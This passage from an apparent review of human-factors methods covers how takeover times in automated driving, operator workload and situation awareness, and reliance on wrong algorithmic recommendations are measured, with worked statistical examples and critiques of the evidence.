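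These measures can rank the same two drivers in opposite orders. Suppose both are travelling at 100 km/h when the car requests a takeover, seven seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. One brakes after 1.5 seconds at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The other checks the mirror first and brakes after 3.5 seconds at 5 m/s².

| | Fast driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
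| Peak deceleration | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision | 5.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Distance left after stopping | 105 m | 20 m |

The fast driver scores better on takeover time and time to collision, but braked harder than necessary. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from the same moment would have been enough, and a truck following closely might not be able to match an emergency stop. Liang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to interpret minimum time to collision. Some treat a long one as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

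Urgent situations also produce fast responses. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite several experiments in which short time budgets and high mental workload led to quick but hazardous takeovers, with severe braking or steering. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, write that in simulators, a period of automated driving led to worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres. The delay may cause the aggressive manoeuvres, since a driver who responds late has less room to brake or steer gently.

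Many studies don't measure the quality of the takeover. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a review, assessed the full text of 107 papers and excluded 21 because they measured no objective aspect of quality. Studies that do measure quality use many different measures. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and find no accepted standard among them.

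### Why the mean misleads

Takeover times have a long right tail, because a driver can be many seconds slower than average but not many seconds faster. A lognormal distribution has this shape. As an illustration, suppose that the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its logarithm, σ, is 0.4. The chance of missing a budget *B* is then

P(*T* > *B*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*B* / 2.5) / 0.4)

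where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A five-second budget is 1.73 standard deviations above the median, and about 4% of drivers miss it. About 0.5% miss a seven-second budget. The mean is 2.7 seconds, which gives no hint of either figure.

Distributions with the same mean can have very different tails:

| σ | Median | Mean | Miss 5 seconds | Miss 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.65 s | 2.7 s | 0.08% | Less than 0.001% |
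| 0.4 | 2.50 s | 2.7 s | 4% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.26 s | 2.7 s | 9% | 3% |

The σ of 0.4 may be optimistic. In 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. In a lognormal distribution this ratio is e^(σ²/2), which implies a σ of about 0.48. With a median of 2.5 seconds, about 7% of drivers would then miss a five-second budget and 1.6% would miss a seven-second one, which is triple the seven-second failure rate at a σ of 0.4.

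The mean also leaves out drivers who never respond, since they have no takeover time. If 2% of drivers never respond and the rest follow the distribution with σ = 0.4, the share who miss a seven-second budget rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and no budget, however long, would bring it below 2%. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers sometimes failed to react in the experiments they reviewed, which biases the published means downwards. They conclude that their data cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule for a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

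A driver who takes over just before the time budget runs out may still be too late, because steering around an obstacle also takes time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, drivers needed at least four seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard to keep collisions at an acceptable rate. If the same held in the illustration, a seven-second budget would leave three seconds for the takeover, and about a third of the drivers would need longer.

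### What changes takeover time

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, the largest such analysis at the time. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to estimate how much each change raised or lowered the mean takeover time.

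| Change in conditions | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

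The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability, and that a more cautious older driver may start sooner.

Many of the average takeover times may be too short because of practice. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same participants under several conditions, so many of their data come from people who had just practised. On the road, a driver might go months without a takeover, so the first takeover in an experiment, which is about a second slower, is the better guide.

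Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover times measured under one time budget cannot be used to predict failures under another. A 2013 experiment listed by Liang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. If both groups' times followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.4, about 0.9% of drivers would miss the five-second budget and about 0.8% would miss the seven-second one. Using the five-second group's times to predict failures under the seven-second budget would give only 0.07%. This calculation assumes that slow drivers slow down by the same proportion as everyone else, and some may not. But Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), as the calculation requires. Much of the benefit of extra time is likely to appear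 as mirror checks and gentler steering, which a count of missed budgets would not measure.

Liang and colleagues build on this work by reviewing 100 articles on how long drivers take, how long they get and how well the takeover goes. Researchers have most often tested a budget of seven seconds, but recommendations range from 5 to 15. The review therefore proposes that the car should calculate a budget for each takeover:

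time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time to complete the manoeuvre and to allow for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues estimated its size from ten studies by subtracting the typical takeover time from the time budget each study recommended. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

This estimate is weaker than it looks because in eight of the ten studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have worked better. Liang and colleagues also propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows and then slowly declining as drivers lose alertness or mistake an early request for a false alarm. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis to test and have not fitted a curve to data. The right budget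 may also differ between groups, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Predicting a particular driver's takeover time is also difficult. The review identifies 23 factors that affect it, many of which interact. Sensors in the wheel and pedals reliably indicate the position of the driver's hands and feet, but measures of the driver's mental state are still at an early stage. If the car predicts 2.5 seconds for a driver who needs 6, the error uses up the buffer and leaves the driver little time for the manoeuvre.

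Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators, and only five used real cars. Drivers tend to respond faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average response time of 1.14 seconds. But manufacturers' test drivers watch the road as their job, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would respond. Ordinary participants also tend to respond faster in road studies than in simulators, and they speed up further over repeated rides. Simulators are probably better for showing which conditions slow drivers down than for measuring how many seconds drivers take.

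### When no request comes

Every time budget discussed so far begins with a request. If the controller fails without warning, takeover time also includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem. The starting point is also harder to define, because it could be the moment when the fault occurs, when its effects become visible or when a careful driver would have recognised the danger. These moments can be several seconds apart, so researchers have to state which one they used.

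In Level 2 driving, the driver must watch the road throughout, and problems normally arise without warning. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers met hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. With the automation on, they began their first manoeuvre significantly later and had a shorter time to collision than when driving manually. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), which concerns tests in real vehicles, describes two actual crashes in which the car gave no warning before the impact.

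*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle that it did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reconstructed these events from video in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The test car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver was controlling it from the back seat. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car, first came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact, when it suddenly changed lane. The test car neither braked nor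 gave a warning. Participants had been told that the system had limits and that they had to intervene when necessary, and they received reminders if they looked away for too long.

A shortage of time does not fully explain the crashes. Afterwards, each driver rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, while all 26 with low trust avoided the obstacle in the same three seconds. Both groups showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, so the high-trust drivers had not generally noticed it later. But they began to steer a median of only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust group.

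Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to do so. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite having been told about the system's limits.

The main weakness of this explanation is that drivers answered these questions after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may exaggerate their earlier trust to explain why they did nothing. Low attention throughout the drive may also have contributed, since about 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. The timing of the responses still fits the theory well, and it was measured from video rather than recalled by the drivers.

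Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). The groups are small enough that a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction would be consistent with the result. The requirement also did not make drivers steer earlier, which suggests that it can't solve the problem on its own in this kind of situation. It might help more if the car suddenly steered the wrong way, because a driver already holding the wheel could resist.

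A mean takeover time would hide much of this failure. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, none braked and ten also never steered. Those ten had no takeover time, so the mean would exclude them.

Strictly speaking, the simulated system had not failed. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a silent failure, in which the system does not work as intended, from a declared limitation, such as an object that its sensors cannot detect. The driver gets no warning in either case, but a silent failure could be even harder to handle because no instruction could have prepared the driver for that particular fault.

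### From measurements to pass marks

Car makers use data like this to decide how strict a system's safety requirements should be. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each possible malfunction on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The standard calls the last scale *controllability* and gives approximate percentages for it. The final column below shows how many drivers would have to pass a test, without any failures, to establish each percentage with 95% confidence.

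| Class | Description | Share who can avoid harm | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure | – |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | 299 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | 29 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | – |

The three ratings determine the safety level of the design, from A to D, with D the strictest. For a malfunction with the highest severity and exposure, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. A favourable finding about drivers' ability to control the malfunction therefore permits less stringent engineering. If that finding is wrong, drivers are less able to control the malfunction than assumed, and the engineering is also less stringent than it should be.

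Testing 299 drivers for every malfunction would be expensive. The standard accepts a much smaller test as evidence for C2, in which 20 out of 20 drivers must succeed. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a perfect result supports a success rate of about 85% with 95% confidence, which is also the figure the standard gives. That is below the 90% in the definition of C2. A system that only 85% of drivers could control would belong in C3, but it would still pass 4% of the time. Good systems can also fail, because even if 99% of drivers can control the malfunction, at least one of 20 will fail to do so in 18% of tests.

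The choice of drivers can matter more than these percentages. If 28% of all drivers would crash, as in the track experiments, the chance that 20 out of 20 would succeed is about 0.1%, so the test would almost certainly expose the problem. But the 26 drivers with low trust all avoided the obstacle, and any 20 of them would have earned a perfect score. Participants who expect a trick, or who have had no time to develop trust in the system, could make a dangerous design look controllable. Half an hour of faultless automation before the event is therefore an essential part of a realistic test. (ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the limits of a system that works as designed, such as one that cannot detect a garbage bag.)

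For cars that keep their lane automatically at Level 3, UN Regulation 157 specifies what the car must do if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, rather than requiring a certain share of drivers to respond. The car must keep driving during a transition period and strengthen the warning within four seconds of the request. If the driver still has not responded after 10 seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally brings it to a stop. It may begin sooner after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

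In the lognormal illustration, about 0.03% of drivers would need longer than 10 seconds if σ = 0.4, and about 0.2% if σ = 0.48. Those drivers would not necessarily crash, because the car would stop itself, although a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous. Missing the time budget is therefore much less serious than in a Level 2 car, where only the driver is responsible for avoiding the obstacle.

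To give the driver the full transition period, the car must identify the need for a takeover well in advance. For a planned event, such as the end of the stretch of road on which the system can operate, it must request a takeover early enough to stop in time if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than half a kilometre ahead. If it detects an obstacle only 150 metres ahead, about four seconds remain, and the car must perform the emergency manoeuvre itself. If it does not detect the obstacle at all, it makes no request, and the driver gets no transition period.

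## Measuring workload, attention and situation awareness

Drivers in the test-track experiments failed often enough for researchers to count the crashes. In most realistic tasks nearly everyone succeeds, so a count of failures gives little idea which of two designs is safer. A researcher would need about 770 operators per design to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 3% one at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers therefore also measure operators' workload, attention and situation awareness. Each operator then contributes a score rather than a success or a failure, and about 63 operators per design are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

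The operator's state may also give early warning of failures. Braarud and Pignoni (2023) explain in *Behavioral Indicators* that skilled operators respond to a heavier load by working harder, dropping less important tasks and sharing work with colleagues. Their performance holds up until they run out of capacity, a point researchers call the workload "redline". Two crews could therefore have the same success rate even though one of them could not cope with a second fault. Having too little to do can also harm performance, as Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) point out in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*. Measurements of the operator's state are useful for safety only if they predict failures, and the evidence that they do is uneven.

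### Ratings by the operator

NASA-TLX, the most popular workload questionnaire, has six scales. After a task, the operator rates each one from 0 to 100, with a high score for performance meaning that the operator did badly. In the full version, the operator also compares the scales in pairs and chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times the operator chooses a scale becomes its weight. With made-up ratings:

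| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The "raw" score is the plain average, 300 / 6 = 50. The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. Researchers use both versions, so a score of 60 is hard to interpret unless they report which one it is.

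Some of the scales may be unnecessary. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions and found that fewer scales could reproduce both scores reasonably well. Only 20 pilots flew the missions, so the result may depend on how those pilots use the scales. The finding also shows only that a short questionnaire agrees with a long one, which would be true even if neither measured workload well.

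The main weakness of NASA-TLX is that it usually gives one score for a whole task, based on the operator's memory of it. An operator who was calm for 20 minutes and overwhelmed for two might report a moderate workload, which would hide the two minutes that matter for safety.

SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, uses ratings to measure awareness. The operator rates ten items from 1 to 7. Three of them concern the demand of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four the supply of attention (such as alertness and spare capacity), and three the operator's understanding. The score is

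situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

These made-up ratings show how it works:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Supply | 6 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 22 | 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 |
| Understanding | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 |
| Score from totals | 12 − (16 − 22) = 18 | 16 − (12 − 13) = 17 |
| Score from averages | 4.0 − (5.3 − 5.5) = 4.2 | 5.3 − (4.0 − 3.3) = 4.6 |

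In published studies, some researchers add the ratings in each group, some average them, and others use a short version with a single rating per group. In this example, operator A scores higher on awareness when the ratings are added, and operator B when they are averaged. Adding gives more weight to supply because that group has four items instead of three.

A more serious weakness is that operators cannot rate what they have failed to notice. Someone who has missed a closed valve may find the situation simple and stable and rate its demand at 6 instead of 16, which raises the SART score by 10 points.

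### Questions with right answers

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing what the operator knows. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask questions. In the overheating reactor example, they might ask what the temperature is (perception), why it is rising (comprehension), and whether it will pass the limit within five minutes (projection). They then compare the answers with the simulator's data or the answers of experts who had full information.

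*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, sets out the recommended procedure. Researchers should wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, use two or three freezes per scenario, keep each under two minutes and ask roughly 10 to 15 questions each time. They should also score perception, comprehension and projection separately, because a combined score can hide a weakness in one of them. For example, an operator who answers five questions of each kind and gets five, four and one right scores 67% overall, which looks acceptable despite the operator's poor ability to predict what will happen next.

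SAGAT is limited to simulators because nobody can freeze a real chemical plant. The result also depends on the questions, which an expert has to choose for each scenario. Poorly chosen questions can miss knowledge that the operator needs.

With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question operators without a freeze. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the researcher measures how long the answer takes. The screens stay visible, so an operator who has forgotten a value but knows where to find it still does well. This is arguably closer to real work than a memory test. But operators can postpone a question until a quiet moment, so SPAM may miss the periods of highest workload.

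### Signals from the body and the interface

Other instruments do not rely on what operators say about their own state. Most of them also produce data throughout the task.

| Instrument | What researchers record | Typical score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary task | Responses to an extra task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on | Reaction time and missed signals, compared with doing the extra task alone | The extra task adds to the workload, and operators differ in how much priority they give it |
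| Eye tracking | Direction of gaze, blinks and pupil size | Time spent looking at each display, or how widely the gaze spreads | Looking is not the same as understanding, and pupils also respond to light |
| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | Average interval and its variability | Physical effort and stress also change it |
| Skin conductance | Electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating | Average level and number of short rises | It also responds to heat and emotion, with a delay of seconds |
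| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Ratio of theta waves (about 4–8 Hz) to alpha waves (about 8–12 Hz), which tends to rise with mental effort | Blinks and muscle movements distort the signal, and the cap is intrusive |
| Interface records | Commands, screens opened and alarms acknowledged | Counts per minute and response times | The same action can have opposite causes |

*Gaze entropy* is one way to score eye tracking. If *p*ᵢ is the share of time that the operator spends looking at display *i*, the entropy is

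*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Gaze entropy is 2 bits for an operator who divides attention equally among four displays, and about 0.85 bits for one who spends 85% of the time on one display and 5% on each of the others. The lower figure could come from an expert who has found the fault or from a confused operator staring at the wrong screen, so researchers also need to know which display the operator was watching. Even then, gaze mainly measures perception. The 21 drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the obstacle, so a safety filter that treated gaze as proof of awareness would have wrongly classified all of them as aware.

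Heart rate is similarly ambiguous. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris recorded the heartbeats of F/A-18C pilots during instrument approaches in a flight training device. Both the heart data and the NASA-TLX ratings differed between most levels of difficulty. But *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes studies in which a higher average heart rate went with better SAGAT scores. A rising heart rate could therefore mean that the operator is overloaded or has noticed the problem.

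Interface records are attractive because control systems already store them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) argue that operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily work. They tested whether interface records could predict correct alarm responses among 92 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Braarud and Pignoni looked for signs of high workload in 21 technical reports from the Halden laboratory. In demanding scenarios, crews acknowledged fewer alarms, lost their overview of the plant and left discussions unfinished. In one study, crews were stuck on a single procedure step for 10 to 15 minutes. Operators also opened more screens when they distrusted a reading, which may be good practice rather than a sign of trouble. Braarud and Pignoni found no study that had tracked these signs across different levels of workload,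 so nobody yet knows where the redline would appear in them.

### How well the measures predict performance

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Researchers often describe a correlation of about 0.3 as moderate, and one that size accounts for 9% of the variation in performance. This is enough to compare the averages of two designs, but far too weak to predict whether a particular operator will miss the next alarm.

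SAGAT has the strongest record of the awareness measures. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that it detected differences the researchers had expected, for example between novices and experts, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure and had enough participants. The figure for SPAM was 64%. A measure can be good at detecting such differences without being good at predicting errors.

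Endsley also found that SAGAT scores predicted performance, but critics argue that her way of selecting results could exaggerate the link. With 20 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, keeping only the significant positive results from such studies will give an estimate of at least 0.44, more than twice the true value. An independent analysis would also be useful because Endsley invented SAGAT, although the studies she reviewed came from many different researchers.

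*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with unmanned vehicles on an inspection task in which situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. This supports using high workload as a warning sign of poor awareness, but the link could differ in work where a heavier load also forces the operator to look at the plant more often.

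### Classifying workload at Halden

The Halden researchers tried to estimate workload without questionnaires or sensors on the body. Braarud, Bodal and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Speech Features, Plant System Alarms, and Operator–System Interaction*, observed six crews of three operators in 12 scenarios on a full nuclear control room simulator. The operators rated their own workload every two minutes. The researchers then trained algorithms to predict the ratings from speech, alarms and use of the interface.

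| Data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alarms and interface actions, all crews | 61% |
| Speech, all crews | 63% |
| Speech, alarms and interface actions, all crews | 67% |
| Separate model for each operator | 72% on average, from 39% to 98% |

The best result across crews is therefore 67%, and the algorithm achieved 61% without speech. Braarud and Pignoni later quote an accuracy of 72% for the study, but this is the average for models fitted to individual operators. Such a model needs training data from the operator it will monitor. Its accuracy also depends on how varied that operator's ratings are. If an operator almost always chooses the same category, a model could reach 98% by always predicting that category.

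Accuracy conceals the most important failure. Braarud (2019), in *Dynamic estimation of operator cognitive workload from operators' speech and human-system-interface logs*, presented preliminary results with the same overall accuracy of 67%. The ratings fell into three categories:

| Operator's own rating | Number of intervals | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
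| Low | 240 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Medium | 281 | 69 | 212 | 0 |
| High | 34 | 8 | 25 | 1 |

The algorithm recognised one of the 34 intervals with high workload and classified eight of them as low, so it would have been almost useless as a warning of overload. Its accuracy would still have been 67% if it had never predicted high workload. Always guessing "medium" would have been right 51% of the time, so the algorithm learned something about the difference between low and medium.

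This test may have been too easy, like the test of the model that predicted action times on a nuclear control panel. Braarud divided the intervals at random, so neighbouring intervals from the same operator could be split between the training and test data. A stricter test would use a crew left out of the training data.

Simple laboratory tasks have given better results. Braarud cites two experiments that classified three levels of workload from speech alone with 78.9% and 84.4% accuracy, using tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Operators in a realistic scenario move around, talk to each other and choose their own strategy, all of which can change their speech independently of workload. In *Assessing cognitive workload using cardiovascular measures and voice*, Magnusdottir, Johannsdottir and colleagues suggest that differences between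 people's voices and bodies may explain why earlier attempts had trouble distinguishing more than two levels.

### Disputes about validity

Critics have long suspected that freezing a simulation changes the awareness the researcher wants to measure. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that the questions act as cues, so an operator who has just recalled the coolant temperature may watch it more closely afterwards. Endsley replies that none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, whereas six of 15 found that SPAM did. Asking questions during the task may therefore disturb operators more than stopping it.

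The reply does not fully answer the objection, because operators could perform equally well overall while paying more attention to whatever the researcher asked about, and small studies can easily miss a modest effect. A more direct test would be to ask only half of the operators about the coolant temperature at the first freeze and see whether that half notices a later change in it sooner than the others. The existing evidence is fairly reassuring for comparing two designs under the same procedure, but less so for estimating how aware operators would be on an ordinary shift, when nobody asks them anything.

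The evidence against self-rated awareness is stronger. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and the answers to SAGAT or SPAM questions. SART scores did correlate with NASA-TLX and with the operators' confidence. Task outcome can also influence the scores, since people who succeed tend to rate their awareness more highly. This suggests that SART mainly measures how confident and busy operators felt. That can still be useful, because an overconfident operator is unlikely to ask for help or check the automation. To identify such operators, researchers could compare SART scores with SAGAT scores, but they should not substitute one for the other.

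Two measures may also disagree only because both are noisy. A measure's *reliability*, from 0 to 1, is the share of its variation that is not random error. If two measures capture exactly the same thing, their highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In one study of nursing students, estimates of SAGAT's reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. If SART's reliability were 0.7, the highest expected correlation between the two would be about 0.51 to 0.71. Noise could then largely explain an observed correlation of 0.4, but not one near zero.

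The calculation is only a rough guide. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to different questions correlate, and SAGAT questions deliberately cover different kinds of knowledge, so a low value need not mean random error. The reviews behind *Measuring Situation Awareness* reported no reliability figure for SART. Researchers cannot say how much of the disagreement is noise until they measure how consistently each instrument scores the same operator in similar conditions.

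Eye-tracking studies give some support to the view that the measures capture different things. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, found ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four reported a significant correlation. In some of the other six, gaze was more strongly associated with performance than the direct measure of awareness was. Pure noise in the gaze data would not produce that pattern. Workload measures can also disagree even when both are correct. For example, when operators work harder to keep a process stable, their effort ratings rise while their performance stays the same.

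### Continuous monitoring

Several research groups want to move these measurements from the laboratory to daily work. Fortune and colleagues argue that a system could adapt to the operator if it had real-time estimates of separate kinds of workload, such as cognitive, visual and auditory. For instance, it might show a message on screen when the operator is already listening to two people.

*Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing cognitive monitoring in four phases, with air traffic control as the main example. Volunteers would first play a simple computer game while wearing sensors that record signals such as heart rate variability, eye movements and skin conductance. The researchers would drop irrelevant or redundant sensors, then repeat the process in a partial simulator, a full simulator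 and finally at work. This would keep the early phases cheap and spare controllers the bulky prototypes. But a signal that is useless for a volunteer playing a game might be valuable for an experienced controller, and the researchers could discard it before testing it on any controllers. The paper reports no results.

False alarms could be a major obstacle. Suppose a monitor checks an operator every two minutes, and dangerous overload is present in 1% of checks. The monitor detects 80% of these cases but also gives a warning in 10% of the other checks. Over an eight-hour shift of 240 checks, the operator would get about two correct warnings and 24 false ones. By contrast, the preliminary Halden algorithm made no false predictions of high workload but missed 33 of 34 cases. If the controller automatically takes over tasks after each warning, false alarms would also repeatedly change the operator's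 job.

Operators may also object to monitoring because they fear that employers will use the data to evaluate and remove staff. Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge this fear and recommend being transparent and introducing monitoring gradually. The fear is a problem for measurement as well as morale, because operators who expect a penalty for slow responses could acknowledge alarms promptly without reading them.

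## Measuring whether operators catch the algorithm's errors

An operator can be alert and well informed and still approve a wrong recommendation. To find out how often this happens, researchers mix recommendations they know are wrong with correct ones and record which ones operators accept. This measures whether operators catch errors more directly than a workload or awareness score does.

### Planting the errors

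The experiment has four steps:

1. Collect cases that have an established right answer.
2. Attach a recommendation to each case, and make a chosen share of them wrong. Researchers often simulate the algorithm so that they control where it errs.
3. Let operators decide each case, and record whether they accept or reject the recommendation.
4. Score the recommendations on their own, and have comparable operators decide the same cases without them.

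The fourth step gives scores for the algorithm alone and the human alone, and the score for both together means little without them.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 physicians and advanced practice providers worked through medical emergencies and each received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations. They knew the system could make mistakes, but the researchers didn't tell them how often because a stated accuracy might have changed how carefully they checked. In some cases the display only summarised information about the patient, so the researchers could separate the effect of advice from that of better information.

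Measuring the effect of wrong advice requires an unaided score for comparison. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers and 76% of the online workers' answers were wrong too. These percentages overstate the effect of the wrong labels, because some of these people would have made the same mistakes without them. The control group, which saw no labels, is better evidence of the effect because it got significantly fewer of the same questions wrong.

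A stricter method, used in the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), records each person's judgement before the advice appears and counts only the correct judgements that wrong advice overturns. Testing people without advice after they have used the algorithm is riskier because they may keep making its errors, a finding that *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* attributes to Vicente and Matute.

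Following wrong advice is a *commission error*. Operators also make *omission errors*, in which they miss a problem because the algorithm did not report it. An experiment that plants only wrong advice cannot detect omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation in its design.

### An example with 200 recommendations

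Suppose an operator reviews 200 recommendations from a grid assistant, and 20 of them are wrong.

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong recommendations | 8 | 12 |
| 180 right recommendations | 9 | 171 |

If the operator finds the right action after rejecting a wrong recommendation, and takes a wrong one after rejecting a right recommendation, the operator and algorithm together are right 171 + 8 = 179 times. The algorithm alone would have been right 180 times. The operator caught 40% of the errors but also overturned nine right recommendations, which made the total slightly worse.

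The over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is also the conditional failure probability in this test. The under-reliance rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%.

Researchers do not agree on how much acceptance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which concerns decision support in industry, lists three definitions of excessive reliance:

- People accept recommendations more often than the algorithm is right.
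- They accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones.
- They accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right advice when they would have been wrong.

The operator in the example accepts 91.5% of recommendations from an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, which is excessive by the first definition. It is not excessive by the second definition, because the operator accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations and 95% of the right ones. To apply the third definition, we would need to know what the operator thought before seeing the advice.

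*Signal detection theory* separates an operator's ability to recognise errors from the operator's readiness to reject recommendations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects (0.40), and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of right ones rejected (0.05). The theory assumes that every recommendation seems wrong to the operator to some degree, and that the operator rejects those for which this degree exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the degree follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another, centred higher, for wrong ones.

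*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *response criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) = −0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.4

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2 ≈ 0.95

An operator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to reject recommendations.

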